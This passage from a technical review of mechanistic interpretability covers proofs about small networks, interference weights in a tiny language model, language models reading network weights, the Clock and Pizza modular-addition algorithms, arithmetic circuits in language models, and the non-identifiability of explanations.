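| Also use the simple attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy. The second guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower and takes about four million times less work. The third reduces the work by another factor of 16 but guarantees only 70% accuracy, although the networks are right almost every time. Versions of the third proof without special methods for limiting the errors guaranteed practically nothing. The guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely, so their tightness also measures how faithful the explanation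 is.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. In these networks, a product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole product with a simple pattern and lose little. When they simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the four errors reinforcing one another in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

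The reason is that random errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If a second layer adds up a hundred such results, the typical total is about 10 and the worst case is 1,000, so the worst case has gone from 10 times the typical total to 100 times. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel, because the errors have no structure to describe. If so, an explanation can capture everything that matters in a deep network and still not lead to a proof. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens.

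### A 10-parameter success and a 432-parameter failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, set an even stricter test in *AlgZoo* (2026). Its researchers trained tiny networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They define an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy that comes from reasoning about its weights instead of trying examples. They also measure, in bits, the coincidences in the weights that the explanation has to mention. The explanation provides full understanding if this measure, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

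The smallest network has two neurons and 10 parameters, and it handles lists of two numbers. ReLU neurons are linear except where they switch on or off, so the plane of possible inputs divides into a few wedges, and the difference between the two logits is linear within each. The researchers checked each wedge and found that in most of them, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that match to about one part in 2,000, so it errs only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of coincidence, which they considered close to the amount training must have produced.

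Counting wedges becomes impractical as networks get deeper, because the number of wedges can grow exponentially. ARC's researchers believed they had more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters. As of January 2026, they had not done the same for a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate.

The researchers did understand some of its neurons very well. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, one holds the previous maximum and the other holds how much the new number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and the sum is always the current maximum. Three more neurons track how far the latest number falls below a maximum. For two of these, that maximum leaves out one earlier number, which helps to identify the second-largest. Using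 this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC's researchers could not match them to anything in their handmade version. Their descriptions of the first five are also only approximate, and nobody had worked out the combined effect of the errors. So the researchers knew a good way to do the task and knew that the network does something like it, but they could not derive the network's accuracy from this.

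### Reading a tiny language model from its weights

Language has no rule that gives the correct answer in advance, as arithmetic and sorting do, so an explanation of a language model has to come from the model itself. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to read a language model the way a programmer reads code. They trained a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code, then rewrote it as a list of direct connections.

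The usual weights are hard to interpret because they connect tokens and neurons to the residual stream, whose individual dimensions have no clear meaning. Multiplying the weights that write to the stream by the weights that read from it gives "virtual weights", which measure the direct effect of one part on another, such as how much the token "IN" raises the logit of "E". Turner and colleagues also replaced the model's 1,024 neurons, many of which would have been polysemantic, with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. The rewritten model matches the original exactly except for the transcoder's errors, but it has about 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the original.

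Many of these weights exist only because the residual stream is too small. It has 256 dimensions, while the model has 4,096 tokens and 4,096 features, so their directions have to overlap. In two dimensions, for example, the best way to separate three directions is to place them 120 degrees apart. Pushing along one of them by 1 then pushes against each of the others by 0.5, whether or not anything in the training text justifies it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called such side effects interference weights and described them as a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

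Turner and colleagues found that the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, so it has little effect, and the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But someone reading the weights in order of size would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions".

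To find such weights, the researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful, but those with smaller effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size was a poor predictor of both how much it affected the output and whether it was helpful.

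Most of the virtual weights can be removed, but the remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, damaged the model badly. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Many of these contribute very little, and the researchers estimated that keeping 2.4% of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, could preserve 90% of the total benefit. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%.

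Even the weights that matter can be misleading when read one at a time. One feature is active mainly at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Those weights are almost irrelevant because the same positional information also arrives through the attention heads with the opposite sign, and the two nearly cancel. The feature depends on attention to nearby code, and its most important direct weights are negative and keep it inactive on other blank characters.

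Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still too dense to interpret in these terms. They suspect that better units would help. For example, the model may group tokens by language or part of speech, with the important connections running between groups.

### Language models as readers

Another AI system might be able to study a network with 50 million weights, which is too many for a person. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could read a small network's printed weights and, with no other information, tell which game the network had learned to play. They also reported that it could repair networks and write new ones.

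Follow-up studies examined where such answers come from. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that a network's shape can reveal its purpose. For example, 32-by-32 inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even without looking at the weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) therefore included untrained networks to detect answers that did not come from the weights.

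In the largest of these studies, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Some required building or modifying a network, and others required working out a fact about one. Astra could write its own analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It solved 83% of the problems.

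Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from a network's weights alone, and 514 of the 742 whose answers depend on how the network behaves on real data that Astra could not see. On problems that required reading a property off a network, it solved all 60 whose answers followed from the weights, with or without a stated statistical assumption, and 65 of the 126 whose answers depended on unseen data.

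The successful answers are often real explanations. One set of networks contains several counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps pass before each output repeats. Suppose one counter triggers a signal on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and another on steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. The signals coincide on step 9 and every 12 steps after that. If the second counter triggered only on even steps, they would never coincide, because the first triggers only on odd ones. Astra read the counters from the weights and applied this kind of reasoning on a larger scale. In one network it found a cycle of 26,966,815,349,760 steps, although a single run could show only 1,024. It solved all 20 problems of this type without running any of the networks. For another set, it found the largest output each network could produce for any input in an allowed range, and confirmed the results with exact proofs.

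But a program wrote the weights in both sets. Astra solved all 478 problems about constructed networks, and 241 of its 243 failures involved networks with learned weights. Constructed networks contain counters and logic gates by design, so success with them is only weak evidence about trained networks.

In one group of failures, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of each of ten dog-and-cat classifiers so that pairs of similar breeds counted as one class. It averaged the two breeds' weights, and none of the networks passed. Any photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging lowers the right class's score and another class can score higher. Taking the larger of each pair of weights would have worked on eight of the ten. Astra found that rule itself after the researchers told it that the last layer never receives negative inputs, which it could have checked.

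Newer models may avoid some of these failures. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave newer models 30 problems from the types on which Astra had done worst. Astra had solved 13 of them, and its successor Astra 6.2 solved 29, including 14 of the 15 that involved unseen photographs. Because they chose problem types on which Astra had done poorly, part of this gain could be chance. The networks studied were also small, with at most about 400,000 learned parameters, and none was a language model.

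Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked whether a model like Astra needs a network's weights to explain it. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in most of the data. In one version, risk started to rise once a laboratory value passed 6. Astra had to explain each network and write a simpler formula that reproduced its predictions. They counted a relationship as recovered if its direction in the formula was correct and it was at least half as strong as in the network.

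With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six runs, and its formulas were often poor because it could not do the arithmetic. When Liu and Yang gave it a calculator that could run the network, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

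Twelve of the 39 successes came from runs in which the calculator gave Astra only the network's predictions, not its weights, and the results were just as good. With the calculator, Astra did not need to know anything about the neurons. These networks had at most 20 inputs and smooth responses, so Astra could describe their behaviour accurately through experiments alone, but such a description may not show how a network computes its predictions. The formulas were also incomplete, explaining between 88% and 98% of the variance in the networks' predictions.

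### What the successes have in common

ARC's 10-parameter network is the clearest case of a completely explained trained network. The modular addition network comes close, if the explanation only has to cover how it gets the right answers. Both have very simple inputs. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, the pairs of numbers modulo 113. ARC's network takes infinitely many inputs but treats them in only a few ways. Turner and colleagues' tiny language model has about 10³⁶ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

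Mathematicians also already understood the structure of these tasks, so researchers knew what to look for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much this knowledge matters. Earlier researchers had found that networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which made multiplication look like a messier and less interpretable computation than addition.

They had looked for the wrong waves, the ones that suit addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives the fifth power of 3. That is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranged the numbers modulo 113 by their exponents, a few frequencies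 stood out, the neurons fell into clear groups, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the tiny language model looks dense for the same reason. But mathematicians knew the right arrangement for multiplication from number theory long before anyone trained a network to multiply, and there is no comparable theory for arranging the tokens and features of a language.

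## Do networks solve the same task by different algorithms?

The exclusive-or network described earlier outputs its first neuron's activation minus twice its second's. Another network with two hidden neurons gives the same answers for all four inputs:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first neuron is active only when x1 is larger, and the second only when x2 is larger, so the output is the size of the difference between the inputs. When both inputs are on, neither neuron is active, whereas in the earlier network both neurons are active and cancel each other out.

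The two networks behave differently on inputs other than 0 and 1. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, the earlier network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. Ablating the second neuron turns the earlier network into a counter, while this one still gets every answer right except for (0,1). Each network has a complete explanation, but knowing that a network computes exclusive-or is not enough to work out its explanation.

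### Clock and Pizza

Trained networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers by placing them on circles and multiplying their coordinates. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they called Pizza.

Both algorithms turn each number a into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is the frequency. Clock multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b to get a point at the angle w(a+b), and gives each candidate answer c a logit of cos(w(a+b−c)).

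Pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying them:

1. The network finds the midpoint between the two points. Its coordinates are (cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2) and (sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2).
2. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same sum modulo p share this line, and the lines for different sums divide the circle like cuts in a pizza. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.
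3. The MLP layer doubles the angle to w(a+b) and keeps the distance. Points on opposite sides of the centre are half a turn apart, which doubling makes a full turn, so it no longer matters which side the midpoint was on.
4. Comparing the result with each candidate c gives a logit of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Averaging requires only addition. Doubling an angle requires little more than absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as they do in the second exclusive-or network. Clock needs multiplication, which attention can perform because a head multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that depends on the tokens.

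The extra factor in Pizza's logits is a weakness. For example, in addition modulo 13 with k = 1, so that w = 2π/13, the points for 2 and 3 are neighbours, and their midpoint is almost on the circle. The points for 2 and 8 are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines for different sums are hard to tell apart.

| Inputs | Factor with k = 1 | Factor with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
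| 2 and 3 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.11 for 2 and 3, but by only 0.014 for 2 and 8. The second frequency is strong for 2 and 8 but weak for 2 and 5. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs that are weak at one frequency are strong at another. Clock also benefits from several frequencies, but it has no weak pairs.

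### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, and found that they differed on two measures. Constant attention gives both numbers the same weight regardless of their values, so it can only add their vectors.

The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In Pizza, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so changing either has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing either vector depends on the other. A score of 1 means the two effects always match. The network with constant attention scored 0.99, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

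The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the correct answer's logit. In Pizza this logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for all pairs with the same difference. The measure divides the typical spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs, so a low score suggests Pizza. The scores were 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

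Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and removed the rest of the input vectors. With a single circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%. The other network's accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles.

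A good fit between a formula and the logits is weaker evidence. On isolated circles, Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, but Clock's formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in logits generated with the other. The paper therefore tests how much Pizza's formula adds after fitting Clock's. For the paper's own networks, it added at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, so those networks had Clock's pattern.

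To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention at different points between constant and ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change happened when attention was closer to ordinary. The researchers attribute this to width making the MLP layer more capable while helping attention less. After several tries, they got a network with fully ordinary attention to learn Pizza by making it eight times as wide as their standard one.

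These comparisons cover only networks whose input vectors form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, but some of the remaining networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. They also found that one network can run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and suggested that some networks mix Pizza and Clock.

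### How the neurons double an angle

In Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found neurons that approximate an integral. Each neuron has its own shift of the same wave, and the integral doubles the angle.

The approximation improves quickly as neurons are added. If a + b = 0, the integral for the right answer is 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced shifts give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons divided among four frequencies, and its shifts are only roughly even. Its actual error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The error bound they could prove without running every pair was much looser, at 48% to 70%.

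The midpoint's distance from the centre scales the input to every neuron and therefore the sum of the neurons' outputs, which is how the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| reaches the logits. Yet when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's full logits, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%.

They traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave in most of the neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. In the example modulo 13, the factor −cos(w(a−b)) is 0.97 for 2 and 8, where Pizza is weakest. For 2 and 3 it is −0.89, which lowers a logit that is already large. The second wave therefore evens out Pizza's strong and weak pairs and makes the logits resemble Clock's.

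Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same extra waves, but thought they mattered little by the end of training because removing them hardly changed the accuracy. Both findings can be true, because the network usually picks the right answer without the extra waves, but an explanation of its actual logits has to include them.

The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the main frequency of every neuron's input matched that of its output. The other 51 each had at least one neuron whose frequencies did not match, though often fewer than ten.

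### One algorithm after all?

Some researchers think Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm described in too much detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 3 and 5 determine its remainder modulo 15. For example, 14 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 with remainders 2 and 4.

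A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, but a neuron can do something similar. Modulo 67, a wave with frequency 11 completes almost exactly one cycle every six numbers. A neuron that follows this wave responds almost equally to 1, 7 and 13, and so narrows the answer down to a rough group. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and when their contributions are added up, one answer scores clearly higher than the rest. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of implementing the same strategy.

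McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers, some with attention and some without. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with simple waves, the networks kept their full accuracy under a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted. In transformers, however, neurons beyond the first layer fit well only when extra waves in a+b were added.

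The researchers compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but the abstract algorithm leaves out details that affect a network's behavior. For example, the Pizza algorithm implies that a network will be less sure of 2 + 8 than of 2 + 3, which does not follow from the abstract algorithm alone.

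Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not arise in ordinary training. They examined one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and one of their Clock networks. In both, the inputs to groups of first-layer neurons with the same frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as they should if the network adds the two points. They then trained hundreds of networks and found the pair of numbers that most activates each neuron. The distributions of these pairs in networks with constant and ordinary attention were 0.03 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. Both were at least 0.17 from a third type of network, which receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together.

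This is good evidence that Clock and Pizza networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it does not show that they are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' proof assumes that every neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. In networks with ordinary attention, they found some neurons that also respond to a wave in a+b, which means attention does some multiplying. When they recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, neither measure always separated the two types of network, but the types were still 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity.

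The third type of network has logits like Clock's, with little dependence on a−b, although it has no attention to multiply with. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, if each neuron gets one random shift for a and another for b, and its output weights are shifted by the sum of the two. Averaging over independent shifts removes the dependence on a−b, so the network has no weak pairs. Clock-like logits therefore do not show that a network multiplies the way Clock does.

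The dispute is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality from weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns but may encode them differently. Results on modular addition support the weak version. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks trained on this task arranged the numbers in a circle. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a similar view of language models, based on networks up to the size of Pythia-70m. It holds that separate training runs produce the same features but represent them in different directions, and that a rotation aligns them.

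### How language models add

General-purpose language models also learn arithmetic, and researchers have described their methods in at least three ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models combine many narrow rules. The team studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

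One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within some range. Each rule is weak alone, but together they can determine the answer. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another numbers from 155 to 165, and a third numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets a boost from all three.

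Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules on a list they had drawn up. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if its rule covered more than 60% of the prompts that activated it most. Ablations gave stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one kind of rule cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and usually by less on other prompts. More rules applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied.

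Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The models they studied represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles at a regular interval while climbing steadily, so a position on it captures both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. As *Close enough?* (2026) summarises the finding, the models manipulate the helices for a and b to build a helix for a+b. This resembles Clock, which turns two points on a circle into a third.

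In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found parallel paths for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. For example, if the first puts 36 + 59 between 88 and 97 and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method behind this work in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable component, so the paths consist of learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues later found features for the last digit and the tens digit in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

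The three accounts overlap. A rule about even numbers is a wave with a period of 2, and a rule about last digits is a wave with a period of 10. A rule about ranges gives the rough size. The accounts disagree about how organised the mechanism is. Nikankin and colleagues see an unordered collection of rules, and regard the waves that earlier researchers found as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark see a single geometric operation. The studies used different models, prompts and methods, so part of the disagreement may come from what each team set out to measure.

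### From a task to a mechanism

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions, which require addition modulo 12. They found that, to get the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The model represents the months in a circle, and the small networks described above suggest that it would move around this circle instead.

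They showed this by copying activations between prompts at layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, and never named a month. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12. In 63% of cases where the model had named the wrong month, copying still produced the right sum, so many of its mistakes came after the addition.

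Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in this layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer on a circle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22. As in the Pizza networks, the answer appears in the sum of many neurons' outputs.

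Ablating the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. This is one of the most detailed neuron-level accounts of a calculation in a language model, and it suggests that the calculation is more organised than a loose collection of rules. But it covers one step in one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

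On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons also read one number with the gate vector and the other with the up vector, then multiply the results, which no single ReLU neuron can do. Gated neurons can thus do some of the multiplication that the Clock algorithm does with attention. A model's architecture affects which algorithms it learns easily, so even a well-understood small network can be a poor guide to a larger one built differently.

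We therefore can't infer a network's algorithm from its task alone, or from how it represents its inputs. Llama represents months in a circle, which suggested the wrong algorithm. Similarly, correct answers to exclusive-or don't show which of two networks produced them. A circuit found in one network is only a hypothesis about another until someone tests it there.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes AI systems, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in the same model trained from another random starting point. Circuits can also differ within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* split tasks into variants, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.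 However, circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it changed how common the words in the prompts were.

Researchers can still explain a particular network by examining its weights and running ablations, without assuming that other networks work the same way. Both exclusive-or networks have complete explanations, and Yip and colleagues explained the neurons of Pizza networks in more detail than anyone had explained those of the original Clock network. A network that runs several methods at once needs a longer explanation, but that explanation can include each method. Whether the evidence about one network supports only one explanation is a separate question.

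The variety does add to the work of explaining networks. If strong universality held, researchers could study one model thoroughly and reuse most of the results. If only the weak version holds, Barez and colleagues warn, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others, and researchers would have to redo much of the work for each new model.

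## Can one network have several explanations that all pass the tests?

The two exclusive-or networks in the previous section needed different explanations because their weights differed. But a single network with fixed weights can also fit more than one explanation. The second of those networks computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), and someone could describe its last step in two ways:

- The output is on when at least one neuron is active.
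- The output is on when exactly one neuron is active.

Both descriptions give the right answer for every input, because the two neurons are never active together. To choose between them, a researcher has to create a state that no input produces. If the researcher runs the network on (1,0) and copies in the second neuron's activation from (0,1), both neurons are active and the output becomes 2. The output should stay on under the first description and turn off under the second, so this result supports the first.

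Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term, and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria. Ordinary inputs alone do not make either description of this network identifiable, but the swap rules one out.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

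Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual criteria allow only one explanation. They trained networks on logic functions such as exclusive-or, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tried both strategies researchers use on larger models.

One strategy starts with a circuit. The team ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network and kept those that made no errors. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The team accepted an assignment of values to neurons if every interchange intervention changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted.

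In an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits were perfect. They had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000. The team tested only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 possible placements.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team skipped the largest circuits to save time.

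Training affected how many explanations a network had. When networks were trained to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added function, up to four. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the interpretations per circuit increased so much that total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Some untrained networks compute a logic function by chance, and these also had several explanations.

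Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit for exclusive-or counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, so adding a connection that doesn't change those answers produces another perfect circuit. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some pairs differ only on a combination of activations that never occurs, as do the two descriptions at the start of this section.

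Other pairs disagree about what one neuron means. Half of the 24 interpretations read it as "the inputs are not both on", and the other half as "neither input is on". The neuron's activation is high when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. As the thresholds in the list show, the two readings divide these three levels at different points. A description that includes all three levels covers both readings.

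Four of the 56 algorithms that the team tried on the same network also fitted it. Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as "on". Some differences go beyond labels, though, because in one of these algorithms the value of "or" could be stored in either of two neurons.

### Algorithms that fit untrained networks

To test an algorithm with swaps, researchers need a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. In a neuron-level explanation the map is simple, because each variable corresponds to particular neurons. Many researchers also allow linear maps, which rotate the activations so that a variable can correspond to a direction spread over many neurons.

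Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, if the map can be as complicated as one likes and a few other conditions hold. The most important of these are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output. The possible inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must have enough neurons and layers for the algorithm's steps.

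The network that adds three digits, described earlier, shows why this is possible. If each of the 1,000 inputs produces different activations, a complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activations and label it with the sum of the first two digits, the sum of the last two, or any other value the algorithm requires. When an experimenter changes the label, the map can supply activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The fit is then no evidence of how the network adds, because the map is doing the arithmetic.

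Sutter and colleagues also tested this on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares the items within each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the last. With flexible non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. With the most flexible map, even untrained networks gave the answer the algorithm predicted after more than 80% of swaps.

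They then tested the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" on Pythia, a family of language models built for research. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These experiments go further than the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

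One response is to restrict the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Maps that use individual neurons are even stricter and generally scored worst. But other researchers have found information that networks store in non-linear ways, so a strict map could miss a real mechanism. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, since nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even some linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

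Testing the map on new kinds of input helps. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with another set. A map that works only for the names it was trained on is probably a lookup table. One of the algorithms for the task with pairs also fit poorly under every map they tried, though they attribute this to the maps still being too simple.

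Restricting the map to neurons does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their placements already used individual neurons.

### Explanations as estimates

Untrained networks have produced misleading results with other methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many regions that some passed by chance.

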